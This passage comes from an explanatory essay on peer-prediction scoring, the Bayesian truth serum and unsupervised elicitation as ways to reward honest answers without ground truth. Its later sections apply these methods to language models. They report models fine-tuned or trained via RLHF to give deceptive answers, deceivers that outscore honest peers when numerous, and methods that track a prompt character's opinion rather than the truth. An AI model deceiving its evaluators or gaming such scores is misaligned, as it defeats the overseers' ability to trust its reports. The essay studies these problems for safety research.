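Mutual information is attractive as a score because a reviewer's report can't carry more information about the peer than their private signal did, whatever rule they use to turn the signal into the report. If one reviewer reverses 10% of their verdicts at random, agreement falls to 64.4% and the mutual information falls to 0.042. A reviewer who always says "flaw" provides no information about the peer and scores 0.

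But the overseer gets that zero only by basing the payments on the reviewers' actual reports. The payments of 0.307 and −0.446 assume honest reviewers. If the overseer fixes those payments in advance and both reviewers always say "flaw", they match every time and earn 0.307 per paper, almost five times what they would earn by reporting honestly. If the overseer tracks the reports instead, the baseline for "flaw" is 100%, because the second reviewer says "flaw" on every paper. The first reviewer's verdict can't improve on that baseline, so the gain is ln(1/1) = 0.

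Estimating how often each pair of verdicts occurs takes many questions, and Kong and Schoenebeck's proof assumes infinitely many. Under that assumption, honest reporting earns at least as much as any alternative whatever the other respondents do, which is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium. The incentive to make an effort is weaker. A reviewer who doesn't read the papers earns nothing, but one who does also earns nothing if the peers haven't, so careful reading is worthwhile only for reviewers who expect enough others to do the same.

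Mutual information stays the same when the labels are swapped. If both reviewers reverse every verdict, saying "flaw" when they find none and "no flaw" when they find one, they still agree 68% of the time and score 0.066. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful scheme without prior knowledge about the questions can reward honesty strictly more than such a relabelled equilibrium. A little prior knowledge may be enough, though. Liu and colleagues show that their method can distinguish true forecasts from inverted ones if the overseer knows whether more or less than half of the true answers are "yes". That wouldn't help with these two reviewers, since exactly half the papers are flawed, but a few papers whose status the overseer already knows would show whether the verdicts were reversed.

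The method also pays only for information that is at least partly reflected in other people's answers. A reviewer earns nothing for finding a flaw that has no bearing on what anyone else reports, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to learn what only one respondent knows.

### Scores that need only a few questions

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a simpler way to make constant answers worthless. Their score rewards agreement on the same question and penalizes agreement across different questions. In the two-question version given in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022), a respondent gains 1 point if their answer to question 2 matches the peer's answer to question 2, and loses 1 point if it matches the peer's answer to question 1. Honest reviewers in the example score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Reviewers who always say "flaw" match both of the peer's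 answers and score 1 − 1 = 0.

This version handles only two possible answers, and it assumes that respondents are right at least half the time. Shnayder and colleagues extended it in 2016 to questions with more answers. Their version, correlated agreement, treats two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would produce. If reviewers choose among "sound", "minor flaw" and "serious flaw", for example, "minor flaw" from one and "serious flaw" from another may count as a match. The overseer has to know or estimate which pairs match. Also, if two answers match all the same answers, a respondent may lose nothing by reporting one in place of the other. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) interprets payments of this kind as unbiased estimates of a form of mutual information, so they fit Kong and Schoenebeck's account even though the formula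 looks different.

Kong later found a score that makes honesty the best policy whatever others do, as in the infinite case, but with a fixed number of questions. It uses the determinant of the table that counts how often each pair of answers occurs. With two possible answers, four questions are enough:

- The overseer splits the four questions into two pairs.
- A pair scores 1 if each respondent gave different answers to its two questions and they agreed on both. It scores −1 if each gave different answers and they disagreed on both. Otherwise it scores 0.
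- Both respondents receive the product of the two pair scores.

In the example, each pair averages 0.18, so the product averages 0.032. Constant answers make every pair score 0. Randomly reversing answers shrinks the determinant, so it can't raise the average payment. The overseer doesn't need to know anything about the prior or assume that the reviewers are usually right. The drawback is noise, since the payment is 0 for about 92% of sets of four, even when the reviewers answer honestly.

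The table gives the two reviewers' expected rewards per question or set of questions. The columns use different units, so rewards can be compared only within a column.

| What the reviewers do | Payments fixed in advance | Estimated mutual information | Agreement minus cross-question agreement | Determinant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| One reverses 10% of verdicts | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.144 | 0.021 |
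| Both always say "flaw" | 0.307 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both reverse every verdict | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Only one reverses every verdict | −0.205 | 0.066 | −0.18 | 0.032 |
| Both follow the same irrelevant cue | 0.307 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under the multi-question scores, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to give the same answer every time. If your peer always says "flaw", you earn nothing whatever you do, so you may as well say it too. The scores only remove the incentive to choose that equilibrium. Everyone reversing their answers also remains an equilibrium under all of these scores.

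The last row is the most worrying. Suppose both reviewers say "flaw" whenever a paper has more than five authors, which is true of half the papers and unrelated to quality. They agree every time on the same paper and only half the time across papers, so every scheme rewards them far more than it would for honest answers. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that questions look alike in advance and that respondents use the same strategy on all of them. Liu and colleagues also assume that respondents' signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, and they say that without this no mechanism can reliably draw out honest forecasts. This assumption can fail without collusion. Two reviewers who learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook would earn the same reward for following it sincerely.

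When the assumption does hold, Liu and colleagues can reward accuracy, not just correlation. They treat a peer's answer as an answer key with mistakes in it, estimate how often it is wrong, and correct for that. If the peer is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, the overseer computes the forecaster's proper score as though the peer were right, and again as though the peer were wrong. The reward is 0.8 times the first score minus 0.2 times the second, all divided by 0.6. Averaged over the peer's mistakes, this equals the forecaster's score against the true answer. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, the method assessed forecasters' true accuracy better than earlier peer-prediction scores did.

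All these results concern respondents who reason their way to an equilibrium. Feng and colleagues ask what happens if respondents instead learn from their rewards, which is closer to how training works. Two learners answer a long series of yes-or-no questions, and on each one they can be honest, reverse their signal, always say yes or always say no. If they are rewarded with Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, and their choices depend only on the total reward each option would have earned so far, they end up either both honest or both reversing. One such learning rule picks options in proportion to e^(βR), where R is that total, much like the idealised training described earlier. It is encouraging that the learners don't settle on constant answers, but the result depends on their having only those four options, none of which lets them follow an irrelevant cue.

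### Letting a later forecast stand in for the outcome

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies peer prediction to Hanson's market scoring rule. The paper addresses questions whose outcome traders would never observe, such as whether a policy caused an effect.

Respondents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast r then takes the place of the truth. Someone who changed the forecast from b to q receives

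Σ r(x) ln [q(x) / b(x)],

which is the usual gain in log score, averaged over the final forecast. Moving the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.101 if the market closes at 80%, and loses 0.061 if it closes at 40%. Repeating the previous forecast earns 0, so a market in which everybody repeats the opening number pays nobody.

The last respondent is a sensible judge because they have seen everyone else's forecasts and have information of their own. If you report honestly and later respondents believe you, your own forecast is your best guess of the final one. But you might score higher by exaggerating to pull later respondents along, because a confident final forecast gives higher scores to those who agreed with it. Hiding your forecast from them doesn't solve this, because you would then gain by hedging towards what everyone believed at the start.

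Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by scoring only respondents who are at least k forecasts from the end of the market and paying the last k a flat fee. Once enough independent information has arrived between a respondent's report and the final forecast, a misleading report barely affects that forecast, so exaggeration no longer pays. For private signals that are right 80% of the time, their formula gives k = 6. To score 20 people on average, the market would close with probability 1/26 after each forecast.

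Honesty is then an equilibrium, and it pays more than the uninformative ones. The relabelled equilibrium remains, although Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible. The proof also needs private signals to be independent given the true answer. Ordinary prediction markets are provably honest under the same condition, but its failure matters more here. The outcome of an ordinary market eventually exposes a shared error, whereas in a self-resolving market each later respondent who shares the error confirms it, and anyone who corrects it loses money.

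*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, is sceptical. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its traders believed that real results would decide their pay, so its accuracy is little evidence of how traders would behave if they knew otherwise. The review describes a market that settles on its own price as "a bubble without a fundamental value". The flat fees and the random ending answer that objection in theory. It is still unknown whether people would behave as the proof requires, and Srinivasan and colleagues say experiments are the most important next step.

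### Tests with people

Researchers have proposed more than two dozen schemes for rewarding honesty without an answer key, but evidence that they make people more honest is limited. An early favourable result came from swissnoise, an online opinion poll platform. Garcin and Faltings (2014) report in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well there as prediction markets and covered a broader range of questions.

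Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested the incentives more directly in *Trick or Treat*, the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to stock 20% or 70% M&M's, and the rest of its sweets were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid them according to everyone's claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either kind. Groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of past claims but couldn't talk.

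The payments followed a scheme by Jurca and Faltings that generalizes the original peer-prediction method. Gao and colleagues varied the payments to see whether doing so could steer players away from uninformative answers.

| Version | Honest play pays, per round | Everyone making the same claim pays | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | All claimed M&M's in about 46% of games; 5% or fewer were honest |
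| Three players, both sweets pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | All claimed gummy bears in 36% of games; under 4% were honest |
| Four players, identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No games were honest |
| Four players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No games were honest |
| One player, flat fee | $0.90 | – | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

In the first version, players reached the uninformative equilibrium without communicating and averaged $1.13 a round, compared with the $0.91 they would have earned by being honest. When the two sweets paid equally, players settled on claiming gummy bears, even though the equal payments were meant to remove any obvious choice. Several said afterwards that they chose gummy bears because these were slightly more common (55% of sweets).

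The four-player versions did stop people from coordinating, but honesty didn't replace coordination. In the version that paid only $0.15 when everyone made the same claim, fewer than 2% of games ended that way. Only 16% of players in that version were honest throughout, and many others seem to have answered more or less at random or always claimed the same sweet. Gao and colleagues suggest that complicated payment rules may have left some players unable to decide on a strategy.

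The comparison favours the flat fee, which did so much better that peer prediction looks harmful here. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, and players on a flat fee had nothing to gain by lying. They also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. When an honest answer takes an hour of careful reading, a flat fee gives people a reason to skip the reading, and Gao and colleagues expect peer prediction to be more useful in such cases. The peer prediction players also stayed in the same groups for many rounds, which made coordination easier than it would be among strangers who meet once.

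None of these versions used the multi-question scores, under which identical claims earn zero. The four-player results suggest that these scores would stop people from settling on one answer but might not be enough to make them honest.

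## Peer prediction as a reward for language models

Peer prediction may suit language models better than people, because training changes a model whether or not the model understands the rule that rewards it. A person has to understand a payment rule before it can influence their answers, and some players in Gao and colleagues' Halloween game apparently never did. But the multi-question scores designed for people need short answers, such as "flaw" or "no flaw", so that the overseer can count how often each pair of answers occurs. Two language models reviewing the same paper will each write several hundred words and never produce the same text, so the overseer will have no repeated pairs to count.

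Qiu and colleagues get around this by using another language model to make the forecasts.

### How the score works

Several models, the participants, answer a question independently. The overseer scores one of them, the source, by how much its answer helps a predictor model forecast the answer of another participant, the target. The predictor makes one forecast without the source's answer and another after reading it. The source receives

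log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The source's score is the gain in log score over a baseline, where the baseline is the predictor's first forecast and the target's answer takes the place of an outcome. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and its reward is its average score as a source. Targets get no reward, but a participant doesn't know which role it has when it answers.

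To get the forecasts, the overseer tells the predictor that Alice and Bob are students who answer questions separately. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The overseer reads off, word by word, the probability the predictor gives to Bob's actual answer, then does the same with a second prompt that leaves Alice out.

In the medical example, suppose the predictor gives a 2% probability to the target's report that the two patient groups overlap. After reading a source that mentions several hundred duplicated patients, it gives that report 8%. The source earns ln(0.08/0.02), or 1.39. A source that calls the paper sound might lower the probability to 1%, and would then lose 0.69. (Real probabilities for long texts are extremely small, but only the ratio matters.)

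The answers include the models' reasoning, which makes up most of the text and so most of the score. The method can therefore score long arguments, which a majority vote can't do, but a source may also score higher just by phrasing its answer the way the target does. Both prompts contain three of the target's earlier answers, so the baseline should account for the target's general style, but probably not for wording that two similar models share on a particular question.

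A model that invents an obscure statistical objection will usually lose under this rule, because the other participants are unlikely to invent the same one. But a model that is the only one to notice the duplicated patients may lose for the same reason, although Qiu and colleagues expect that a well-informed source can help predict less informed ones.

### What the theorems cover

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and predictors share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of honest answers is. It also assumes that a dishonest participant applies some rule that turns its honest answer into a different one. Under these assumptions, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward.

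The proof is similar to those for the earlier schemes. A dishonest answer makes the predictor's forecast worse. When everyone is honest, a source's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which the source can't increase by distorting its answer.

The relabelled equilibrium, in which every model reverses its verdicts, can still give the same reward as honest answers if the predictor knows about the reversal. An honest answer in this theorem is also whatever the model believes, even if that belief is mistaken.

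The shared prior is unrealistic for models with different training data. The second theorem lets each participant and predictor have its own prior, drawn at random from the same population of priors. It needs limits on how strongly one participant's answer can be evidence about another's (I₀) and on how much two priors can differ about the probability of an answer (L₀). Then, with probability 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by lying, provided that the numbers of participants and of predictors are both at least

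16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ],

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The idea is that a lie tailored to one predictor's peculiar beliefs won't work on a large and varied pool.

The formula gives a very large pool. With four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 720 participants and 720 predictors. If the answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives roughly 800,000 of each. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since these numbers are sufficient but not necessary. But the training run used four participants and one predictor, so neither theorem guarantees its result. The first theorem also assumes that the predictor knows the correct probabilities, but the run used a small model that nobody had trained for the role. Qiu and colleagues define a separate score for training predictors but didn't use it.

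### Reversing deceptive training

For the training run, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to give false but convincing answers. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth the size of each participant.

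They first lowered a Llama model's accuracy by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its accuracy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. In each of 120,000 pairs, the favoured answer had the highest peer prediction score among the answers to that question, and the other had the lowest.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, they had a model rate each answer from 1 to 10 and chose the pairs by those ratings. Training on those pairs recovered less accuracy, even when the rating model was Mistral-7B, which is about fifty times as large as the predictor.

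The training did draw out hidden knowledge in one sense, since Llama could answer many of these questions before the deceptive fine-tuning, which presumably taught it to withhold correct answers without erasing what it knew. But three of the four participants were ordinary copies of Llama that were still trying to answer correctly. If the scores worked as intended, most of the favoured answers came from these copies, so the deceptive model was learning from correct answers that they had supplied.

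The judges chose from the same kind of answers, so the comparison is good evidence that peer prediction chose better pairs. It's weaker evidence that the reward can bring out something that no participant reports. A run with only damaged participants would help to separate the two.

Peer prediction training also had little effect on Llama models without the deceptive fine-tuning. If these models had hidden knowledge like the knowledge Gekhman and colleagues found in other small models, the training left most of it hidden. This would be expected if the participants are copies of one model, because copies tend to leave out the same things and are rewarded only for information that also appears in a peer's answer.

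### Do weaker predictors resist deception better?

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores alone could distinguish honest from deceptive answers, without any training. In each experiment, the participants were copies of one model, some prompted to be honest and others to deceive. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times as large as the predictor.

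The paper compares the predictor to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can mostly work out the answer alone, so the informant's honesty makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps a lot and a lie does much more harm. For example, if a strong predictor already gives the target's answer a probability of 80%, an honest source can earn at most ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If a weak predictor gives it only 10%, an honest source can earn up to ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

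The pattern held when the participants came from different model families and when half of them were deceptive. It also held for the question-answering model from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which had become misleading through training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues also report less favourable results. They measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with the correctness of answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

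| Size of predictor or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, peer prediction gave wrong answers higher scores on average than right ones, while a judge of the same size had the highest correlation of all between score and correctness. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no variable tend to be low. That helps explain why the correlations are small, but not why peer prediction has negative ones for the two largest predictors.

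One possible reason is that the correlation mixes easy and hard questions. On an easy question, a strong predictor may already give the target's correct answer a probability of 90%, so a correct source can earn at most 0.105. On a hard question, the predictor may give a wrong but common answer a probability of 20%, and a source that repeats the mistake can earn up to 1.61. If so, this would matter less in training, which compares answers to the same question.

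Predictor size also doesn't explain deception detection very well. A 360-million-parameter predictor scored the honest answer above the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-3B. A 3-billion-parameter predictor did so on 44% when they were copies of Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the juror explanation, but Qwen2.5-7B as the predictor averaged 74% across six participant models, slightly more than any of the smaller predictors. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. That seems sensible, though the method then needs at least a few known answers.

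The results also vary by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but at only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' priors differ less in technical subjects. This pattern is inconvenient for overseers, because mathematics, where the correlation is high, is one of the subjects where they most often have other ways to check answers.

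Deceptive participants can also outscore honest ones if there are enough of them. With four Llama participants and Mistral-7B as the predictor, a lone deceiver scored below the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored above them. The participants answered separately, so the deceivers did this without communicating. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models stayed ahead of two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. Even then, an individual deceiver would generally have scored higher by switching to honesty.

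### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short answers and uses Kong's determinant score. One model, the generator, answers a multiple-choice question. Three others, the discriminators, label the answer correct or incorrect, and each earns the determinant score against the other two over a batch of eight questions. The generator is rewarded for agreeing with the majority.

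The method records how likely each discriminator is to say "correct" or "incorrect" about each answer and adjusts those probabilities over ten rounds, without changing the models' weights. Each round multiplies a verdict's probability by an exponential of how much that verdict would increase the reward, much like the idealised training described at the start. Chen and colleagues prove that this process converges to honest reporting, but they assume that the discriminators start close to honest reporting and stay close to it.

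Three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each gave these results on two sets of school science questions (ARC), a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) and a set of very hard science questions (GPQA):

| Benchmark | Best single discriminator before | Majority vote before | Majority vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 50.8% | 70.7% |
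| GPQA | 17.4% | 9.2% | 22.5% |

The majority vote improved by up to 20 percentage points. The improvement over the best single discriminator was only 1 to 8 points, so part of the gain came from two weak models no longer outvoting a stronger one. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the weaker two rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, while the strongest rose from 83% to 85%. The GPQA result is poor in any case, since guessing among four options would score 25%.

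The game probably didn't make the discriminators more honest. In theory, a discriminator already gets the highest expected reward by reporting its honest verdict, so it has no incentive to change. If the original verdicts were honest, the rise from 60% to 86% must have come from something else, most likely the other discriminators. The proof of honesty assumes that each discriminator applies one fixed reporting rule to every question, but the updates change its verdict on each question separately, which allows it to move towards its peers. Chen and colleagues describe the result as learning between models. This learning is useful, but it combines what the models already report and doesn't reveal what they withhold.

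Moving towards its peers can also lead a discriminator to the wrong judgment. In one of the paper's examples, the generator wrongly attributes the surface cracks on Europa, a moon of Jupiter, to "tectonic movements". Two of the three discriminators correctly rejected this answer at first, but all three accepted it after the updates.

The proof also requires the discriminators' verdicts to be independent once the true answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the models run separately. But models that cannot confer can still share an error they learned in training. Two of the three discriminators are built on Qwen models, and one of those is the same model as the generator.

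### Scoring a model's answers against each other

The peers don't have to be different models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score one model's answers by how well they predict each other across many questions. They start with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training on human feedback, and a set of claims to label "true" or "false". The mutual predictability of the labels is

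Σ log P(label i given claim i and all the other labelled claims).

The overseer computes the total by hiding each label in turn and having the model guess it from the rest. The total is high when one concept the model already has, such as mathematical correctness, explains all the labels.

Mutual predictability doesn't subtract a baseline as peer prediction does, so giving every claim the same label can again earn a high score. Suppose half of 100 claims are true and, after reading the other 99 correct labels, the model gives each correct label a probability of 90%. The sum of the log probabilities is 100 × ln 0.9, or −10.5. If every claim is instead labeled "true", the model will predict "true" with near certainty and the sum will be close to 0, the highest possible score.

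Wen and colleagues prevent this with simple logical rules. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, then B isn't better than A. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels with high mutual predictability and few contradictions:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the labelled ones.
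3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the combinations that don't contradict each other and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

Claims can come up again, so the search can correct early mistakes. The overseer then fine-tunes the model on the labels.

The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues at first suspected an error, and one of them repeated the experiment with separate code. Llama models fine-tuned on their own labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models fine-tuned on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, models trained on ICM's labels were 68.0%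 accurate, compared with 65.5% for models trained on crowdworkers' labels.

Another test of ICM is closer to the overseer's problem, because the model was better at the task than people were. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. People got this right about 60% of the time. A model using ICM's labels got 80%, about the same as with correct labels and much better than with labels from people. So coherence can bring out an ability that a model's supervisors lack, at least when the model already has a clear concept of what they are asking for.

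ICM fails when the model doesn't already have the standard it is meant to apply. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the one containing the word "sun" always counted as better, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't favour the word "sun".

They also used the method to train a full assistant. They had Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant against that reward model. On average the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In Anthropic's earlier, more favourable account of the work, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart.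 Another Anthropic reward model graded the assistants in both cases, so these results partly measure agreement with Anthropic's existing training.

### Whether coherence tracks truth

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why this works even though a false view can be just as coherent as a true one. They define coherence as the joint probability that a model assigns to a set of answers, and prove that favouring coherent answers amounts to penalising sets of answers to which the pretrained model assigns low probability. Among penalties of this type, the one based on the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers has the best worst-case guarantee, and the closest prior available is usually a pretrained model.

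On this account, the supervision comes from the model's training text, so the method should work only where the truth is the most natural pattern in that text. This is a particular concern when ICM is applied to moral judgments, as Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei do in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Coherent moral labels might reflect good moral reasoning or merely the most common attitude in the training text, and we can't tell which from the labels' agreement with each other.

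Later work has also questioned how much mutual predictability contributes. Wen and colleagues consider it the main reason for their results, although without the logical rules, the method almost always gave every response comparison the same label. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter replicating the method found that logical consistency appeared to matter much more.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested simpler methods that don't directly optimise mutual predictability. In one of them, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then labels them again with its first labels in the prompt. This produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Examples with random labels may also help by making the task and the answer format clearer to the model. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong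 reason to expect these methods to draw out superhuman knowledge, because the methods may fail where people consistently hold a prominent false belief.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this kind of failure in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they instead added extra punctuation to a solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense.

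Labeling solutions by whether the character agrees with them is coherent, and it is close to what the human simulator does in Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment. Removing the overseer's labels therefore doesn't rule out a model that reports what somebody in the prompt believes.

Political statements caused a similar problem. When Canavan and colleagues asked which statements from a fact-checking website were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. An overseer without an answer key might not notice, because the labels would still be consistent with one another.

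Canavan and colleagues found two further problems that matter for safety work. When 99% or more of the training examples were harmless computer commands, methods trained on them were poor at distinguishing harmless commands from malicious ones. Real monitoring data would probably be at least as lopsided. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgments that have no agreed answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to their answers on the value judgments as to those on the mathematics.

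They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which takes less compute, and didn't fine-tune any models on the resulting labels, so the full method might do better. They also tried averaging many unsupervised classifiers and adding some labelled examples from an easier task. Both helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably on all three problems.

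## The Bayesian truth serum: paying for answers more common than predicted

Original peer prediction works only if the overseer knows how one respondent's answer is related to another's. The multi-question scores don't need that knowledge, but they need answers to several similar questions. In a 2004 *Science* paper, Drazen Prelec of MIT introduced the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which needs only one question and no such knowledge. Each respondent answers the question and makes a popularity prediction, an estimate of how other respondents will answer it. BTS then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted.

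### How the score works

The overseer scores the answer and the prediction separately and adds the two scores. The first part, the information score, is the same for everyone who gives answer k:

ln (x̄ₖ / ȳₖ),

where x̄ₖ is the fraction of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of their predictions of that fraction.

Suppose 65% of respondents say "yes" and everyone predicted that 75% would. "Yes" earns ln(0.65/0.75), or −0.14, and "no" earns ln(0.35/0.25), or 0.34. "No" earns more, even though it is the minority answer, because it was more common than predicted. A payment for agreement would have favoured "yes".

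The second part, the prediction score, is Σ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ), where yₖ is the respondent's own prediction for answer k. It reaches its maximum of zero when the respondent predicts the actual frequencies exactly. In the example, everyone who predicted 75% scores 0.65 × ln(0.75/0.65) + 0.35 × ln(0.25/0.35), or −0.025. If the two parts have equal weight, the payments to the whole group always sum to zero.

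The geometric mean makes the information score sensitive to extreme predictions. If a single respondent predicts that nobody will say "no", the geometric mean for "no" is zero and anyone who says it earns an infinite score. Practical versions therefore keep predictions slightly away from 0% and 100%.

### Why respondents expect honesty to pay

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the incentive with a survey question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated tend to think it is more common than people who haven't, and the average prediction will fall between the two groups' estimates. Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, and so expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. Someone who hasn't exaggerated expects the same of "no".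 This holds even for people who know they are in the minority.

Psychologists have often found that people who give a particular answer think it is more common than other people do. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to wear a "Repent" sign around campus gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing than students who were not. The researchers called this a false consensus and treated it as a bias. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, since your own answer is a sample of one from the population and therefore some evidence of how others would answer.

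The incentive is easy to compute for Miller and colleagues' product ratings, where a pleased buyer predicts that 71% of buyers are pleased and a displeased buyer predicts 54%. If there are many buyers and they are all honest, the information scores are:

| Answer | If the product is good | If it is bad | Expected by a pleased buyer | Expected by a displeased buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pleased" | 0.22 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 |
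| "Displeased" | −0.73 | 0.38 | −0.34 | 0.15 |

Both kinds of buyer do best by being honest. Here the buyers, rather than the overseer, need to know that good products please 85% of buyers and bad ones 45%, or at least to predict as if they knew this.

Honest buyers in this example earn an average information score of 0.077 nats. Prelec showed that this average measures how far one respondent's answer shifts another's belief about the population. A pleased buyer thinks there is a 65% chance that the product is good. Hearing that another buyer was pleased would raise this to 78%, while hearing that the other buyer was displeased would lower it to 34%. Averaged over all pairs of buyers, the relative entropy between the belief after hearing the answer and the belief before is 0.077 nats. BTS therefore uses what a peer already believes from their own experience as its baseline.

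An honest displeased buyer expects to earn more than an honest pleased one because the rarer answer shifts beliefs more. But a pleased buyer who pretends to be displeased expects to lose 0.34.

The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, so people who give the same answer should also make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec point out that in practice the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably. The proof also requires a large group of honest respondents. If the true frequencies of the answers are public knowledge, everyone predicts them correctly and every answer earns zero, so respondents gain nothing by being honest.

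If everyone gives the same answer and predicts it with certainty, each answer earns ln(1/1), or zero, which is less than the 0.077 that honest buyers average. However, with equal weights on the two parts, payments sum to zero whatever the group does, so the group as a whole earns no more by being honest. Relabelled equilibria, where everyone reverses their answers, are possible here too.

### People who recognise things that don't exist

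To test whether the score makes people more honest, Weaver and Prelec asked people which brands, films, historical figures and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up so that the researchers could catch people lying.

In the first experiment, 133 people said whether they recognised each item and predicted how many others would. Some were told that the top third of scorers, on a score that rewarded honesty, would receive $25. The others had a one-in-three chance of winning $25 at random. Within each group, some people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The second experiment paid its 117 participants by BTS after every item and raised the reward for claiming recognition to 25 cents. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

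| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive either way | 20% | 24% |
| Extra pay for claiming recognition | 42% | 55% |
| BTS | 14% | 13% |
| BTS and extra pay for claiming recognition | 14% | 16% |

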